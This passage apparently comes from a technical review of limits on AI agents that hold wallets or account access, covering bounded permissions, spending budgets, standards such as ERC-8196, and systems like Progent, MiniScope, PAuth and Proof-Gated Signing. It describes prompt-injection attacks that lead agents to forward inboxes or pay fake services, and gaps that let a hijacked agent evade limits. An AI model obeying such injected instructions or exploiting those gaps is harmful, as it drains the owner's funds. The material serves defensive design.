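The procedure sometimes fails at the fourth step because the developer hasn't published the function's definition or the data is malformed. In other cases the wallet receives only a hash, a short code computed from the real message, and nobody can recover the message from it. Hu and colleagues found that 12 of the 39 extensions still let users sign such hashes without a warning, through a method called `eth_sign`. Scams using `eth_sign` have taken more than $70 million.

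A call with unreadable data belongs in the unknown class. Blocking it is a better default than human review, because the reviewer would see the same unreadable data, as the Bybit signers did. A clean simulation is also not enough to allow the call, because a contract can detect a simulation and behave differently.

If the software can decode only part of a call, it should give the call the most dangerous label that the undecoded part could deserve. For example, some contracts have an `execute` function that takes a target address and a second block of encoded data to run there. The software may be able to read the outer function but not the inner block.

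If the company still needs to make the call, the best course is to get the contract's source code from its developer, confirm that it matches the code at that address, add the definitions to the list and run the procedure again. If that isn't possible, the company can make the call from a separate wallet that holds only as much as the company is willing to lose and that it never puts money into again.

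## Writing permissions with limits on recipient, amount and time

Once software can distinguish a small supplier payment from an unlimited allowance, the company has to decide which of these calls the agent may make on its own. The permission "This agent may make transfers" covers a whole capability category. A bounded permission limits the recipient, amount and time, as in "This agent may pay listed suppliers up to 5,000 USDC at a time for the next 28 days."

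### The parts of a bounded permission

The table shows the eight parts of a full bounded permission, with examples for the wallet and for an agent that emails reports.

| Part | Wallet | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Transfer tokens | Send a message |
| Target | The USDC contract | The company's mail account |
| Argument conditions | The recipient is on the supplier list | The recipient is in the finance team |
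| Amount per call and per period | 5,000 a payment, 10,000 a week | One attachment a message, 20 messages a day |
| Expiry | 28 days after the owner signs | The end of the task |
| Number of uses | One payment per invoice | One message per report |
| Onward delegation | None | A sub-agent may draft but not send |
| What happens on refusal | Ask a person | Save the message as a draft |

The target and the recipient are easy to confuse. In a token transfer, the transaction's target is the token's contract, and the recipient of the money appears only in the arguments. A list of permitted targets therefore does not limit who gets paid.

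An expiry date on the agent's permission stops new calls but doesn't reverse old ones. If the agent grants an allowance on the last day, the spender can still use it a year later, so the company should cancel unused allowances when the permission ends.

Permissions also need a limit on what an agent can pass to sub-agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for programming agents that sets a ceiling for the whole task before the agent sees any project files or tool results. Sub-agents can receive authority only from within that ceiling. For money, the sub-agents also need to share one spending limit. Otherwise, an agent with a weekly limit of 500 dollars could give a copy of its permission to ten sub-agents, which together could spend 5,000 dollars a week.

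Limits can be stricter if the system reports which limit the agent broke. The agent can then often try again with a smaller amount, in which case the refusal costs almost nothing. The earlier example used a cost of 50 dollars in delayed or lost business for each blocked token approval. An attacker who controls the agent would also see the limit, but could also find it by trial and error.

### Why a limit on each call needs a running total

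A limit on each call is not enough, because an agent can split T3 into 360 payments of 250 USDC. The permission therefore also needs a cumulative budget, and its effectiveness depends on how it counts payments.

The budget should cover all new addresses together, because anyone can create another address for free. It should also count spending over the seven days before each call. If it resets every Sunday at midnight instead, the agent can spend one week's money just before midnight and the next week's just after.

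Token approvals are harder to count because unused allowances accumulate. If the agent may grant 2,000 USDC of new allowances a week and nobody spends or cancels them, they add up to 104,000 USDC after a year. Limiting the outstanding total to 2,000 USDC prevents this, but the company still needs the weekly limit, because when a dishonest spender takes the 2,000, the outstanding total falls to zero and the agent could otherwise grant another 2,000 the same day.

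### A policy for the example wallet

The policy below combines these limits for the wallet with 100,000 USDC. The thresholds of 5,000 and 250 come from the earlier calculation of when a 5-dollar review is worth its cost. The other amounts are illustrative.

| Call | Conditions | Limits | If the call exceeds a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier | Recipient is on the supplier list | 5,000 a payment, 10,000 in any 7 days | Human review |
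| Pay a new address | Any other recipient | 250 a payment, 500 in any 7 days | Human review |
| Set an allowance | Spender is on the list of verified contracts | 1,000 each, 2,000 outstanding, 2,000 granted in any 7 days | Refuse and state the limit |
| Cancel an allowance | Amount is 0 | None | Does not apply |
| Deposit in the company's vault | The wallet owns the deposit | 5,000 a deposit, 10,000 in 28 days | Human review |
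| Withdraw from the vault | The money goes to the wallet | None | Does not apply |
| Swap tokens | Verified exchange, accepted token, wallet receives the result, loss of at most 1% against an independent price | 1,000 a swap, 10 swaps in any 7 days | Refuse and state the limit |

These terms apply to the whole grant:

- The permission belongs to one key, which only this agent uses, and it ends 28 days after the owner signs it.
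- The agent cannot pass any part of it to another agent.
- A signed permit counts as an allowance. An allowance that a permitted swap or deposit uses up in the same transaction does not count towards the allowance limits.
- Only a person can edit the lists of suppliers, verified contracts and accepted tokens. Paying a new address does not add it to the supplier list, since otherwise an attacker could collect one dollar today and 5,000 tomorrow.
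- The system blocks everything else. This includes allowances for unlisted spenders, delegatecalls to code that the company has not checked, and any change to the wallet's owner, program or limits.

The next table runs the nine calls through the policy in order, starting with unused budgets.

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T1: transfer 40 to a known supplier | Run | Leaves 9,960 of the week's supplier budget |
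| T2: transfer 40 to a new address | Run | Leaves 460 of the week's budget for new addresses |
| T3: transfer 90,000 to a new address | Human review | Above 250 |
| A1: approve 500 for a verified exchange | Run | Leaves room for 1,500 more in allowances |
| A2: approve an unlimited amount for the same exchange | Refuse | The agent can ask again for a limited amount |
| A3: approve an unlimited amount for an unknown contract | Block | The spender is not on the list |
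| C1: deposit 1,000 in the company's vault | Run | Leaves 9,000 of the deposit budget |
| C2: swap 1,000 with at most 1% loss | Run | Leaves nine swaps this week |
| C3: hand over ownership of the wallet | Block | Nothing in the policy permits it |

The policy also makes it possible to calculate the maximum loss from a hijacked agent. Suppose an attacker controls the agent for all 28 days but controls none of the listed suppliers or contracts, and reviewers refuse every bad request. The attacker can send himself 500 USDC a week through payments to new addresses, or 2,000 in total. He can also make the agent lose up to 10 dollars on each of 40 swaps, or 400 in total. The maximum loss is therefore 2,400 USDC, compared with 100,000 under a rule that allows all transfers.

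An attacker who also controls one listed supplier's address can take another 40,000, so the policy does not let the agent edit the supplier list.

### Enforcing the limits in the wallet

A smart account can enforce most of this policy itself by accepting a delegated key, which is a second key with fewer powers than the owner's. It works as follows:

1. The owner registers the agent's key with the account, together with its rules.
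2. The agent signs a proposed call with that key.
3. The account checks the signature, the dates, the target, the function and the arguments.
4. The account adds the amount to its stored totals and rejects the call if a total is too high.
5. The account runs the call. If the call fails, the blockchain also undoes the change to the totals.

The network runs the account's transactions one after another, so two requests cannot both spend the last 500 USDC. Software outside the blockchain has to prevent this by reserving the money before it sends each call. The account cannot check whether a payment makes sense, but it can require a second signature from a reviewer's key for calls such as T3. It can also limit both a call's arguments and the measured change in the account's balance.

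Developers proposed two standards in 2024 to make delegated permissions work across different wallets. ERC-7715 defines how an application asks a wallet for a permission, such as spending a certain amount of a token before a certain date, which the owner accepts or declines. Under ERC-7710, the holder of a permission sends it with the intended call to a contract called a delegation manager, which checks the permission and then has the owner's account make the call. ERC-7710 leaves the limits to whoever writes the delegation manager, so a wallet can support the standard and still have a permission with no limit on recipients.

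ERC-8196, a proposal on Ethereum's standards site, is specifically for wallets that AI agents use. Its policies combine coarse and fine controls:

- a list of allowed actions in free text, such as "transfer" and "swap"
- lists of allowed and blocked contracts
- a maximum value per transaction, with an optional maximum per day
- a start time and an expiry time
- a limit on the agent's risk score, which another standard defines

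These fields work well for payments in ether, where the transaction's target is the recipient and its value is the amount. They work much less well for tokens, because the standard policy has no field for a token recipient or a token limit. The proposal measures value in wei, the smallest unit of ether, and a USDC transfer normally sends no ether. T1, T2 and T3 all have the action "transfer", the USDC contract as their target and a value of zero. A policy that allows T1 would therefore also allow T3, unless the wallet's developer added a check on the encoded arguments.

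The proposal also leaves actions as free text. An agent's signed request contains the action's name and the encoded call as separate items, but the proposal does not define which functions count as a "transfer" or how to check the name against the call. Two wallets could therefore interpret the same policy differently. An attacker can also give the name `transfer` to a function that takes over the wallet, as the Bybit theft showed.

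### Progent: rules about tools and their arguments

Writing a detailed policy by hand is reasonable for a wallet that does the same few things every month, but less practical for an assistant that gets a different task every hour. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task and ordinary code enforces them.

A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool call when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule can allow `send_money` when the recipient is on a list and the amount is at most 5,000. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls first, and blocks any call that matches no rule. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

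The rules also have to change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The process has four steps:

1. The model writes a first policy from the user's request alone. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes to allow reading emails and sending Slack messages.
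3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name.
4. One of the emails contains a prompt injection that asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the injection fools the model, it may propose to allow `send_email`.

An SMT solver (a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once) checks whether each change would permit any call that the old policy did not. If it would, as in steps 2 and 4, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker controls the model that writes them.

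On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to represent a careless user, so the solver's check stopped nothing and the improvement came from the model writing good rules. The first policy, without later changes, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the changes were expansions.

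But a low attack rate does not prove that the rules are tight, because the attacks in a benchmark try only a few of the calls that the rules permit. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested defences on thousands of calls that AgentDojo's tasks did not need. They weighted the calls by harm, counting an irreversible payment 27 times as much as an unnecessary read. With this weighting, Progent allowed 10% of the unneeded calls. A list of permitted tool names with no limits on arguments allowed 36%, and a list of the exact arguments each task needed allowed 0.2%.

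In one task, the agent had to read a landlord's notice and raise a rent payment to 1,200. Progent's rules also allowed the agent to set the rent to 0 or 0.01. The rule language can limit amounts, but the model that wrote the rules did not limit this one.

Progent's rules check only the arguments of a single call, so they cannot limit the total across calls. The `send_money` rule above would allow 20 payments of 5,000. The wallet policy's weekly budgets would need a separate counter.

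### MiniScope: the smallest set of existing permissions

Most online services define permissions as OAuth scopes, which an agent's developer cannot change. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of existing scopes that lets the agent finish its task.

MiniScope starts from each service's public list of the methods (operations the service offers) that each scope permits. It treats one scope as broader than another if it permits all the same methods and more. Scope names are poor evidence of this. In Outlook, for example, `Mail.Read` is not narrower than `Mail.ReadWrite` by this definition, although the names suggest it is.

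The agent then submits a plan that lists the methods it intends to use. Choosing the narrowest scope for each method can permit more methods in total than choosing one broader scope that covers several. Suppose scope P permits method *a* and two others, scope Q permits method *b* and two others, and scope R permits *a*, *b* and two others. For a plan that uses *a* and *b*, the narrowest choices are P and Q, which together permit six methods if they don't overlap, while R alone permits four. The problem is common in practice, since 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods are each available through more than one scope.

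MiniScope therefore solves an optimisation problem:

`minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), so that at least one chosen scope permits each method in the plan`

Here `x(v)` is 1 if the solution includes scope `v` and 0 otherwise, and the cost is normally the number of methods the scope permits. MiniScope asks the user to allow the resulting scopes once, for the session or always. It keeps the user's login details away from the agent and checks every call against the permissions granted.

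When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the best set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. The models' mistakes usually gave the agent too much access. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time. A simulation of three months of Gmail requests suggested that users would have to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

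The default cost is a crude measure of risk because it counts methods and ignores how harmful they are. A scope that permits only permanent deletion would have a lower cost than one that permits ten kinds of harmless read. A company can supply its own costs, which would be better based on the severity of each method. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there can also be more than one smallest set, a possibility that MiniScope does not discuss.

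The more serious limit is that MiniScope can only choose among the scopes a service offers. If a bank has one scope for all transfers, the smallest permission that lets an agent pay a $40 bill also lets it send $90,000 to a stranger. Zhu and colleagues accept this and exclude attacks that stay within a granted scope. They suggest optional limits on arguments, but worry that users would stop reading such detailed requests.

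### PAuth: permissions derived from the task

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that choosing better scopes cannot solve this problem. An OAuth scope covers an operator, such as `transfer`. What the user wants to authorize is an operation, such as a transfer of 100 dollars to Bob. They give three reasons why narrower scopes would not close the gap:

- The possible combinations of recipient, amount and date are too numerous for each to have its own scope.
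- Amounts vary continuously, so a service would have to divide them into arbitrary bands.
- Some values do not exist until the task is under way. Nobody can write a scope in advance for "a quarter of my Citi balance".

The first two reasons are weaker than they look, because one rule with a condition such as "at most 5,000" covers many combinations. The third reason is stronger. The paper is also right that a cap does not make every amount below it acceptable. If the user asks an agent to pay 100 dollars, the agent should not pay 499 just because the limit is 500.

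Their system, PAuth, treats the user's request as the permission. Suppose the user writes, "If my Citi credit card balance is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth handles the request in five steps:

1. The user signs the text, and the agent sends it to Citi and Chase.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. The model sees no outside data that could contain a prompt injection.
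3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines each call the bank should receive, which the paper calls a slice. Chase's slice is a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, on condition that the balance is over 1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in a signed record, called an envelope, that states where the number came from. The agent cannot change it without breaking the signature.
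5. The agent asks Chase to make the payment and attaches the envelope. Chase works out that the payment should be 300. If the agent requests 301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or a recipient, using another tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without questions. The other 29 left out details or told the agent to look for them in a file or web page. After the researchers rewrote the unclear requests, all 100 tasks ran without questions.

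The result for the rewritten tasks shows that the method works when a request contains all the information the banks need. The 71% for the original tasks is a better guide to how people write, but a rough one, because those tasks came from a benchmark on prompt injection. PAuth also depends on the user reading each request carefully before signing it because, as Surapani and colleagues warn, a manipulated request could include more than the user intended. Every service involved also receives the full text of the request, which some users may not want.

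PAuth is a poor fit for open-ended jobs. If the company asks its agent to "pay this month's invoices as they arrive", the recipients and amounts will come from documents that do not exist yet, so the user would have to approve each payment. The wallet policy would allow small payments to known suppliers. PAuth also sets no spending limit of its own, so a signed request to send 90,000 dollars to a new address would authorize the full amount. The two approaches work best together, because the policy limits the spending on each task and PAuth checks that each payment is the one the user requested.

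The services also have to provide some protection. If the Citi balance changes between the reading and the payment, PAuth cannot determine which balance the user meant. An agent could repeat an authorized call from another session unless the bank keeps sessions separate.

### Conleash: reusing an earlier answer

People who answer the same permission request many times tend to choose "always allow", which gives the agent more authority than they intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a program that determines whether an earlier answer should cover a later call.

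Conleash describes each call by four features: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (such as reading, writing or deleting). Each feature has an order from narrow to broad. One file is narrower than its folder, for example, and the folder is narrower than the whole disk. This structure is a lattice, and it gives a simple test. An earlier permission covers a new call if the call is no broader on any of the four features:

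`source ≤ allowed source, and destination ≤ allowed destination, and sensitivity ≤ allowed sensitivity, and effects ≤ allowed effects`

If a user lets an agent search the folder `/project/sales/`, Conleash allows more searches there without asking, but asks again if the agent tries to search `/home/`. Permission to read files in the folder doesn't cover deleting them. When several earlier answers cover a call, Conleash applies the most specific one, and it asks the user if equally specific answers conflict.

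Users can also set rules that no later answer can override, such as "never send files outside `/project/` to external recipients". Conleash tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so the agent cannot get around this rule by compressing a file before emailing it.

In tests on 984 recorded sequences of calls, Conleash let 98.3% of harmless calls run without asking the user and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. In a 16-person study, participants chose "always allow" with a limited scope 3.5 times as often as they chose it for a whole tool in the comparison system. This result is encouraging, but the sample was small.

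The comparison is exact, but it relies on a language model to turn each call into the four features. Conleash uses code to check that the model's answer has a valid form, but a label can still be wrong. If the model labelled a deletion as a read, an old permission to read would cover the deletion.

The four features also do not include an amount, a number of uses or an expiry date. If the user always allows a $40 payment to one address, a $90,000 payment to the same address has the same description. Adding an amount would be straightforward because amounts are already ordered. A weekly budget would be harder because whether a payment fits also depends on earlier payments.

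### What current products offer

Agent products often let users control which tools an agent may use but provide fewer ways to limit the arguments it passes to them. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code and the programming tool Cursor have fairly detailed permissions for their built-in functions. For tools that come through the Model Context Protocol, users can usually choose only whether to allow the tool once or always. Claude Code can restrict an "always allow" rule to one project, but the restriction only determines when the rule applies, so a search tool with that permission can still search folders outside the project.

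Products that connect to a user's accounts often ask for permission only once. In December 2025, Zhu and colleagues compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested with the smallest sets that would support the advertised functions. Six connections requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and the extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although the product described the connection as read-only. Claude's connection to Google's file storage requested 45 methods instead of 27, because of an optional scope for changing and deleting files. Either company may have changed these scopes since.

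Claude Code's auto mode has a model judge each call in place of the user. In the *Ajar* tests, Sharma and colleagues found that it allowed 30% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, compared with 36% for the list of tool names and 10% for Progent. It lowered the share of tasks completed only slightly, from 92.4% to 89.0%. The comparison with Progent is inexact because the researchers had to instruct the agent to propose each call and could score only the calls it went on to make.

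Developers who build their own agents can use a separate authorization service. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* describes agents that start with no permissions and receive only those each task needs, such as permission to create a ticket in one project instead of all of them. Developers can also tie a permission to a session or a particular agent, and can make it expire.

If an agent product can only allow or deny whole tools, a company can still set finer limits by making the tools narrower. Instead of `send_transaction`, it can give the agent `pay_supplier`, which accepts only an invoice number. The tool's code looks up the supplier's address, checks the amount against the invoice and the weekly budget, and blocks a second payment of the same invoice. An "always allow" setting is then much less dangerous, as long as the agent has no other way to use the wallet's key.

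## Checking what a transaction does before and while it runs

The wallet policy above allows or blocks a call based on its function and arguments, so the company has to know in advance what each permitted function does. A permission can instead limit a transaction's effects. For example, a wallet could run any call as long as the wallet loses at most 3% of what it trades, leaves no allowance with an unknown address and keeps ownership of its vault. A misleading function name doesn't help an attacker get past such a rule, and an honest exchange can pass it without being on an approved list.

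*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) develops this approach in detail for wallets that AI agents use. The system simulates each transaction, checks its effects against a policy, and has the wallet enforce limits on those effects while the transaction runs. The limits are needed because even an accurate simulation can fail to predict what the transaction will do.

### State drift

A simulation shows what a transaction would do given the state of the blockchain when the simulation runs. The real transaction runs later, when other transactions may have changed prices, balances or contract code. Ghosh calls this change "state drift". It can happen by chance, but an attacker can also cause it, for example by trading ahead of a waiting swap or by replacing the code of a contract they control.

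Hu and colleagues found this problem in all ten of the tested wallet extensions that had a simulator. They call it an inherent limitation, because a simulator cannot determine which transactions will run first. Adding more checks before signing doesn't remove it. *ChainClaw* (2026), a design for blockchain agents, requires a simulation before any commitment and then has a language model reconsider doubtful cases, but both steps rely on the state of the blockchain before the transaction runs.

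Nobody seems to have measured how often drift costs wallet owners money. *Becoming Immutable* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much transaction order matters. It compared how the same transactions ran in different proposed Ethereum blocks, and 34 of 717 user swaps (4.7%) failed in at least one block. Some of these failures protected the user, since a swap fails when the price falls below the user's minimum. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) measured how much computation transactions need when the blockchain's state changes. Trading and other financial transactions made up the largest share of transactions whose computation varied, while only 3% of simple transfers on Ethereum varied. Drift is therefore a bigger concern for C2, the 1,000 USDC swap, than for T1, the payment to a supplier.

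### From simulation to enforced conditions

In Ghosh's design, a program called the guard holds the signing key, so the agent can propose transactions but cannot sign them. The guard handles each proposal in six steps:

1. It runs the proposed calls on a private copy of the blockchain.
2. It lists the effects on the wallet: changes in the balance of every asset with a known price, allowances left over, changes of ownership, payments to outside addresses, and movements of tokens without a known price.
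3. It refuses the proposal if an effect breaks one of four structural rules.
4. It checks a value rule, which limits the loss, at every price within 0.5% of the quoted one.
5. It turns the simulated effects into conditions. The wallet may not send more than it did in the simulation, must receive at least 99% as much, and may not lose any other tracked asset. Payees must receive their money, allowances may not exceed their simulated amounts, and owners may not change.
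6. It signs the calls and the conditions together. The wallet runs the calls, measures the results and cancels the whole transaction if any condition fails.

The four structural rules are:

- Money may go to ordinary addresses only if they are on a list of payees, and only up to each payee's cap.
- No untrusted spender may keep an allowance.
- Contracts that the wallet owns must keep their owner.
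- Tokens without a known price may not enter or leave the wallet.

The third rule protects a vault that the wallet owns, but it does not cover the ownership of the wallet itself. C3 changes the wallet's owner, so the company would need to add a check for that.

The value rule compares two amounts. The loss `L` is the value that leaves the wallet, minus the value that comes in and minus payments to listed payees. The outflow `V` is everything the wallet sends, apart from those payments. A transaction passes if:

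`L ≤ s × V + f, and W_spent + L ≤ W_max`

In the tests, `s` was 3% and `f` was 25 dollars, so the wallet could pay ordinary trading costs. `W_spent` is the total loss so far in the session, and `W_max` is the session budget of 5,000 dollars.

An SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare policies, looks for any price in the range that would break the rule. If it finds one, the guard refuses and reports that price to the agent. Ghosh acknowledges that simpler code could check this rule, because the worst case is always at the edge of the price range. He uses a solver because it would also handle more complicated policies.

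Enforcing conditions during execution is an older idea, and the Stacks blockchain has it built in. According to Stacks' *post conditions*, a transaction aborts if a contract moves assets in a way the transaction's conditions do not allow. Hiro's *post conditions* explains that these conditions check only what an address sends and cannot guarantee what anyone receives. Ghosh's wallet checks both what is sent and what is received.

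### The swap, step by step

Suppose C2 swaps 1,000 USDC for ether at a quoted price of 2,500 dollars per ether, and the agent approves exactly 1,000 USDC for the exchange in the same transaction. In the simulation, the wallet receives 0.398 ether, worth 995 dollars. The swap uses up the allowance, so the transaction breaks none of the structural rules.

The worst prices in the range are $1.005 for USDC and $2,487.50 for ether. The guard compares the loss at those prices with the limit, which is 3% of $1,005 plus $25.

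| Outcome | Ether received | Loss at the worst prices | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.39800 | $14.98 | $55.15 |
| Lowest the wallet will accept | 0.39402 | $24.88 | $55.15 |

Both outcomes pass, so the guard signs the transaction. If another trader pushes up the price so that the swap would return only 0.38 ether, the wallet cancels it.

C2's own 1% limit already makes the exchange cancel the swap if it would return less than 0.396 ether. That limit is slightly stricter than the guard's, but the agent sets it, and in several of Ghosh's attack scenarios the misled agent set the minimum to zero. The guard's condition would still apply in that case and would limit the loss to about 15 dollars at the quoted prices.

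Ghosh's settings are loose for trades this small. A simulated swap could lose about 45 dollars and still pass, mostly because of the fixed 25 dollar allowance, though the company's policy allows a loss of only 10. The company could set `s` to 1% and `f` to zero, but then almost no swap would pass. Even a swap at the quoted price shows a loss of 10 dollars at the worst prices, against a limit of 10.05. To use a strict loss limit, the company would need a narrower price range, which requires a more accurate and up-to-date price source.

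### What the theorem guarantees

Let `Δ` be the list of changes in the wallet's balances and `c` the lowest changes that the wallet will accept. Before signing, the solver establishes that:

`for every price p in the range and every Δ ≥ c: L(Δ, p) ≤ s × V(c, p) + f, and W_spent + L(Δ, p) ≤ W_max`

If this holds and the wallet completes the transaction, the theorem guarantees that the actual result satisfies the value rule at every price in the range. Each credited payee has received at least the credited amount, each checked allowance is within its cap, and each checked contract has kept its owner. This holds whatever happened on the blockchain between the simulation and the execution.

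This holds because the wallet measures its balances before and after the calls within a single transaction, so no other transaction can come between the calls and the check. If the transaction completes, its result is at least as good as `c`, and the solver has already covered every such result.

The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- The guard's code is correct and only the guard can use the key.
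- The wallet's code enforces the conditions correctly.
- The tracked tokens report balances truthfully.
- The true prices lie within the range.
- The policy expresses what the owner wants.

It doesn't cover assets the guard doesn't track, such as collectible tokens, or allowances that never appeared in the simulation. It also doesn't cover messages the wallet signs without sending a transaction, such as permits.

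### Why an unlimited allowance still passes

A2, the unlimited allowance for a verified exchange, shows how much depends on the last assumption. No balance changes in the simulation, so the loss is zero and A2 passes the value rule. The structural rule on allowances applies only to untrusted spenders, and the exchange is trusted. The guard then adds a condition that the allowance may not exceed its simulated amount, but that amount is unlimited. The guard therefore signs A2, just as it signs A1.

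If an attacker later takes over the exchange and empties the wallet, the theft happens in a separate transaction that the guard never checks. The theorem still holds because it covers only the transaction that set the allowance. A3 is blocked because its spender is unknown. The full system refused all 20 test scenarios that left an allowance with an untrusted spender.

Ghosh's test treats an unlimited allowance for a trusted exchange, followed by a swap, as a benign scenario. The system allowed all ten of these, which improved its score. A company that agrees with the policy above would count them as transactions the system should have blocked. The wallet can already enforce caps on allowances, so the company would only need to set a cap of 1,000 USDC for each verified exchange, or require every allowance to be zero when the transaction ends.

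### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 benign, with a simulated wallet holding about $1.85 million. The harmful ones included payments to the wrong address, dishonest exchanges, hidden transfers, ownership changes and five kinds of state drift. He counted a scenario as harmful if, with no defence, an attacker gained money or control, or the wallet's assets were destroyed.

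| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Benign scenarios passed | Value lost to attackers or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Static allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, with no conditions during execution | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system without the check on what payees receive | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

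The full system prevented 131 harmful scenarios. Simulation alone prevented 81, and the difference was the 50 drift scenarios, all of which it missed. In 40 of them, the full system's wallet cancelled the transaction. In the other ten, the attacker could read the conditions while the transaction was waiting but found no profitable trade within them. That result depended on the test's trade sizes and fees. In general, such an attacker could take up to about 1% of what the wallet was due to receive.

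The size of the gap between the two systems therefore depends on how many drift scenarios Ghosh chose to include. The two did equally well on the other 90 harmful scenarios. The allowlist did better than either, stopping all 90. It missed 40 harmful scenarios, all of them drift scenarios that used contracts on the list, and it blocked 20 benign scenarios, including every swap on an honest exchange that was not on the list. Used together, the allowlist and the full system would have prevented all 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 100 of the 120 benign ones.

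Ghosh designed both the system and the scenarios, and he warns against reading the 93.6% as an estimate of its success against real attacks. The test contracts were simplified, and he did not replay any real thefts. An independent audit of his first draft found a serious flaw. The guard counted the amount the wallet intended to pay, so a token that took a large fee could divert most of a payment without the guard recording a loss. Ghosh then added the check on what payees receive, and the fourth row of the table shows the results without it.

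The protection adds little to the cost of a large transaction. It added about 41,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, which would cost between 10 cents and 3 dollars at the fee levels Ghosh considers. The guard typically took less than a fifth of a second to decide.

### The nine failures and the session budget

All nine failures came from one kind of attack, in which the agent traded repeatedly on an exchange that kept a little too much of each swap. Each swap lost about 1.8%, which is within the 3% limit, so no check on a single transaction could have stopped the attack. The session budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760 in each scenario, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without protection.

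The budget resets with each session. An attacker who could start 20 sessions could take nearly all of the example wallet's 100,000 dollars. A budget covering the previous seven days, like those in the company's policy, would close this gap.

A tight budget also blocks benign transactions, because ordinary fees count towards it. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 benign transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, in three of the five sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. When he let the exchanges' prices drift away from the guard's fixed price source, only 155 passed.

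The price range also caused the three needless blocks in the main test. The blocked swaps were of more than $100,000 and cost 2.2% to 2.6%, within the 3% limit, but would have exceeded it at the worst prices.

### A language model as reviewer

Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. One version of the test gave the model the user's task and the decoded calls, and a second version added the simulation. The model prevented 58.3% of the harmful scenarios in both versions, while the full system prevented 93.3% of them.

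Adding the simulation raised the share of benign scenarios the model approved from 85% to 98%, and the number of dishonest exchanges it caught from one of five to all five. But the model did worse at recognising contracts whose code the attacker would replace after the check. It stopped three of those five attacks without the simulation and none with it, because the simulation of the old code looked harmless. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to human reviewers too.

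The model was good at spotting risk before any harm was visible. Without the simulation, it refused all five swaps with no minimum return that an attacker later exploited, and all five harmless swaps of the same kind.

In a smaller test, two Claude models operated the wallet themselves and ignored several of the prompt injections, but both proposed a deposit into a fake service for moving money between blockchains. The guard blocked the deposits because money left the wallet and nothing came back. It would also block deposits into a genuine service for the same reason, so the company would have to list the services it trusts.

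### The same gap outside blockchains

An agent that checks a file and then acts on it has the same problem if someone changes the file in between. Lilienthal and Hong (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) built a test of 66 such tasks. They tried rewriting the agent's instructions, monitoring for changes, and merging separate tools into one so that nothing can happen between the check and the action. Together, the three methods reduced the share of agent runs with this weakness from 12% to 8%. The gain is modest compared with Ghosh's results on drift, though the tests are very different. Unlike an email server, which cannot take back a message, a blockchain can cancel a whole transaction after measuring its result.

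For such actions, the system can at least repeat the check at the last moment. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose that each decision cover one exact action with all its arguments filled in. The resulting permission works once, and the system checks its conditions again when the agent uses it. In each of 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, exactly one attempt succeeded. The researchers note that this does not show that the evidence behind the decision is true or that the action has the intended result.

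In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require a proof that the agent's operation respects agreed constraints. A separate system checks the proof before giving access to the operation. They prove that the constraints hold throughout execution, even if the agent is hostile, but the constraints still have to describe what people want to prevent.

### When a wallet signs more than the user agreed to

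Ghosh's guard doesn't cover payments that the wallet signs and somebody else submits, as in x402. These payments have a separate gap. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, the user signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may buy, from whom and until when. The wallet then signs a payment, and the token contract enforces only what that second signature contains. You and colleagues call the difference the authority gap:

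`authority gap = outcomes the signature permits, minus outcomes the mandate permits`

Suppose the mandate allows one payment of 40 USDC to a supplier for a particular order, submitted by a particular payment service. The usual x402 signature, described earlier, doesn't specify the order or the payment service. An allowance of 40 USDC omits both of these, as well as the supplier and a spending deadline.

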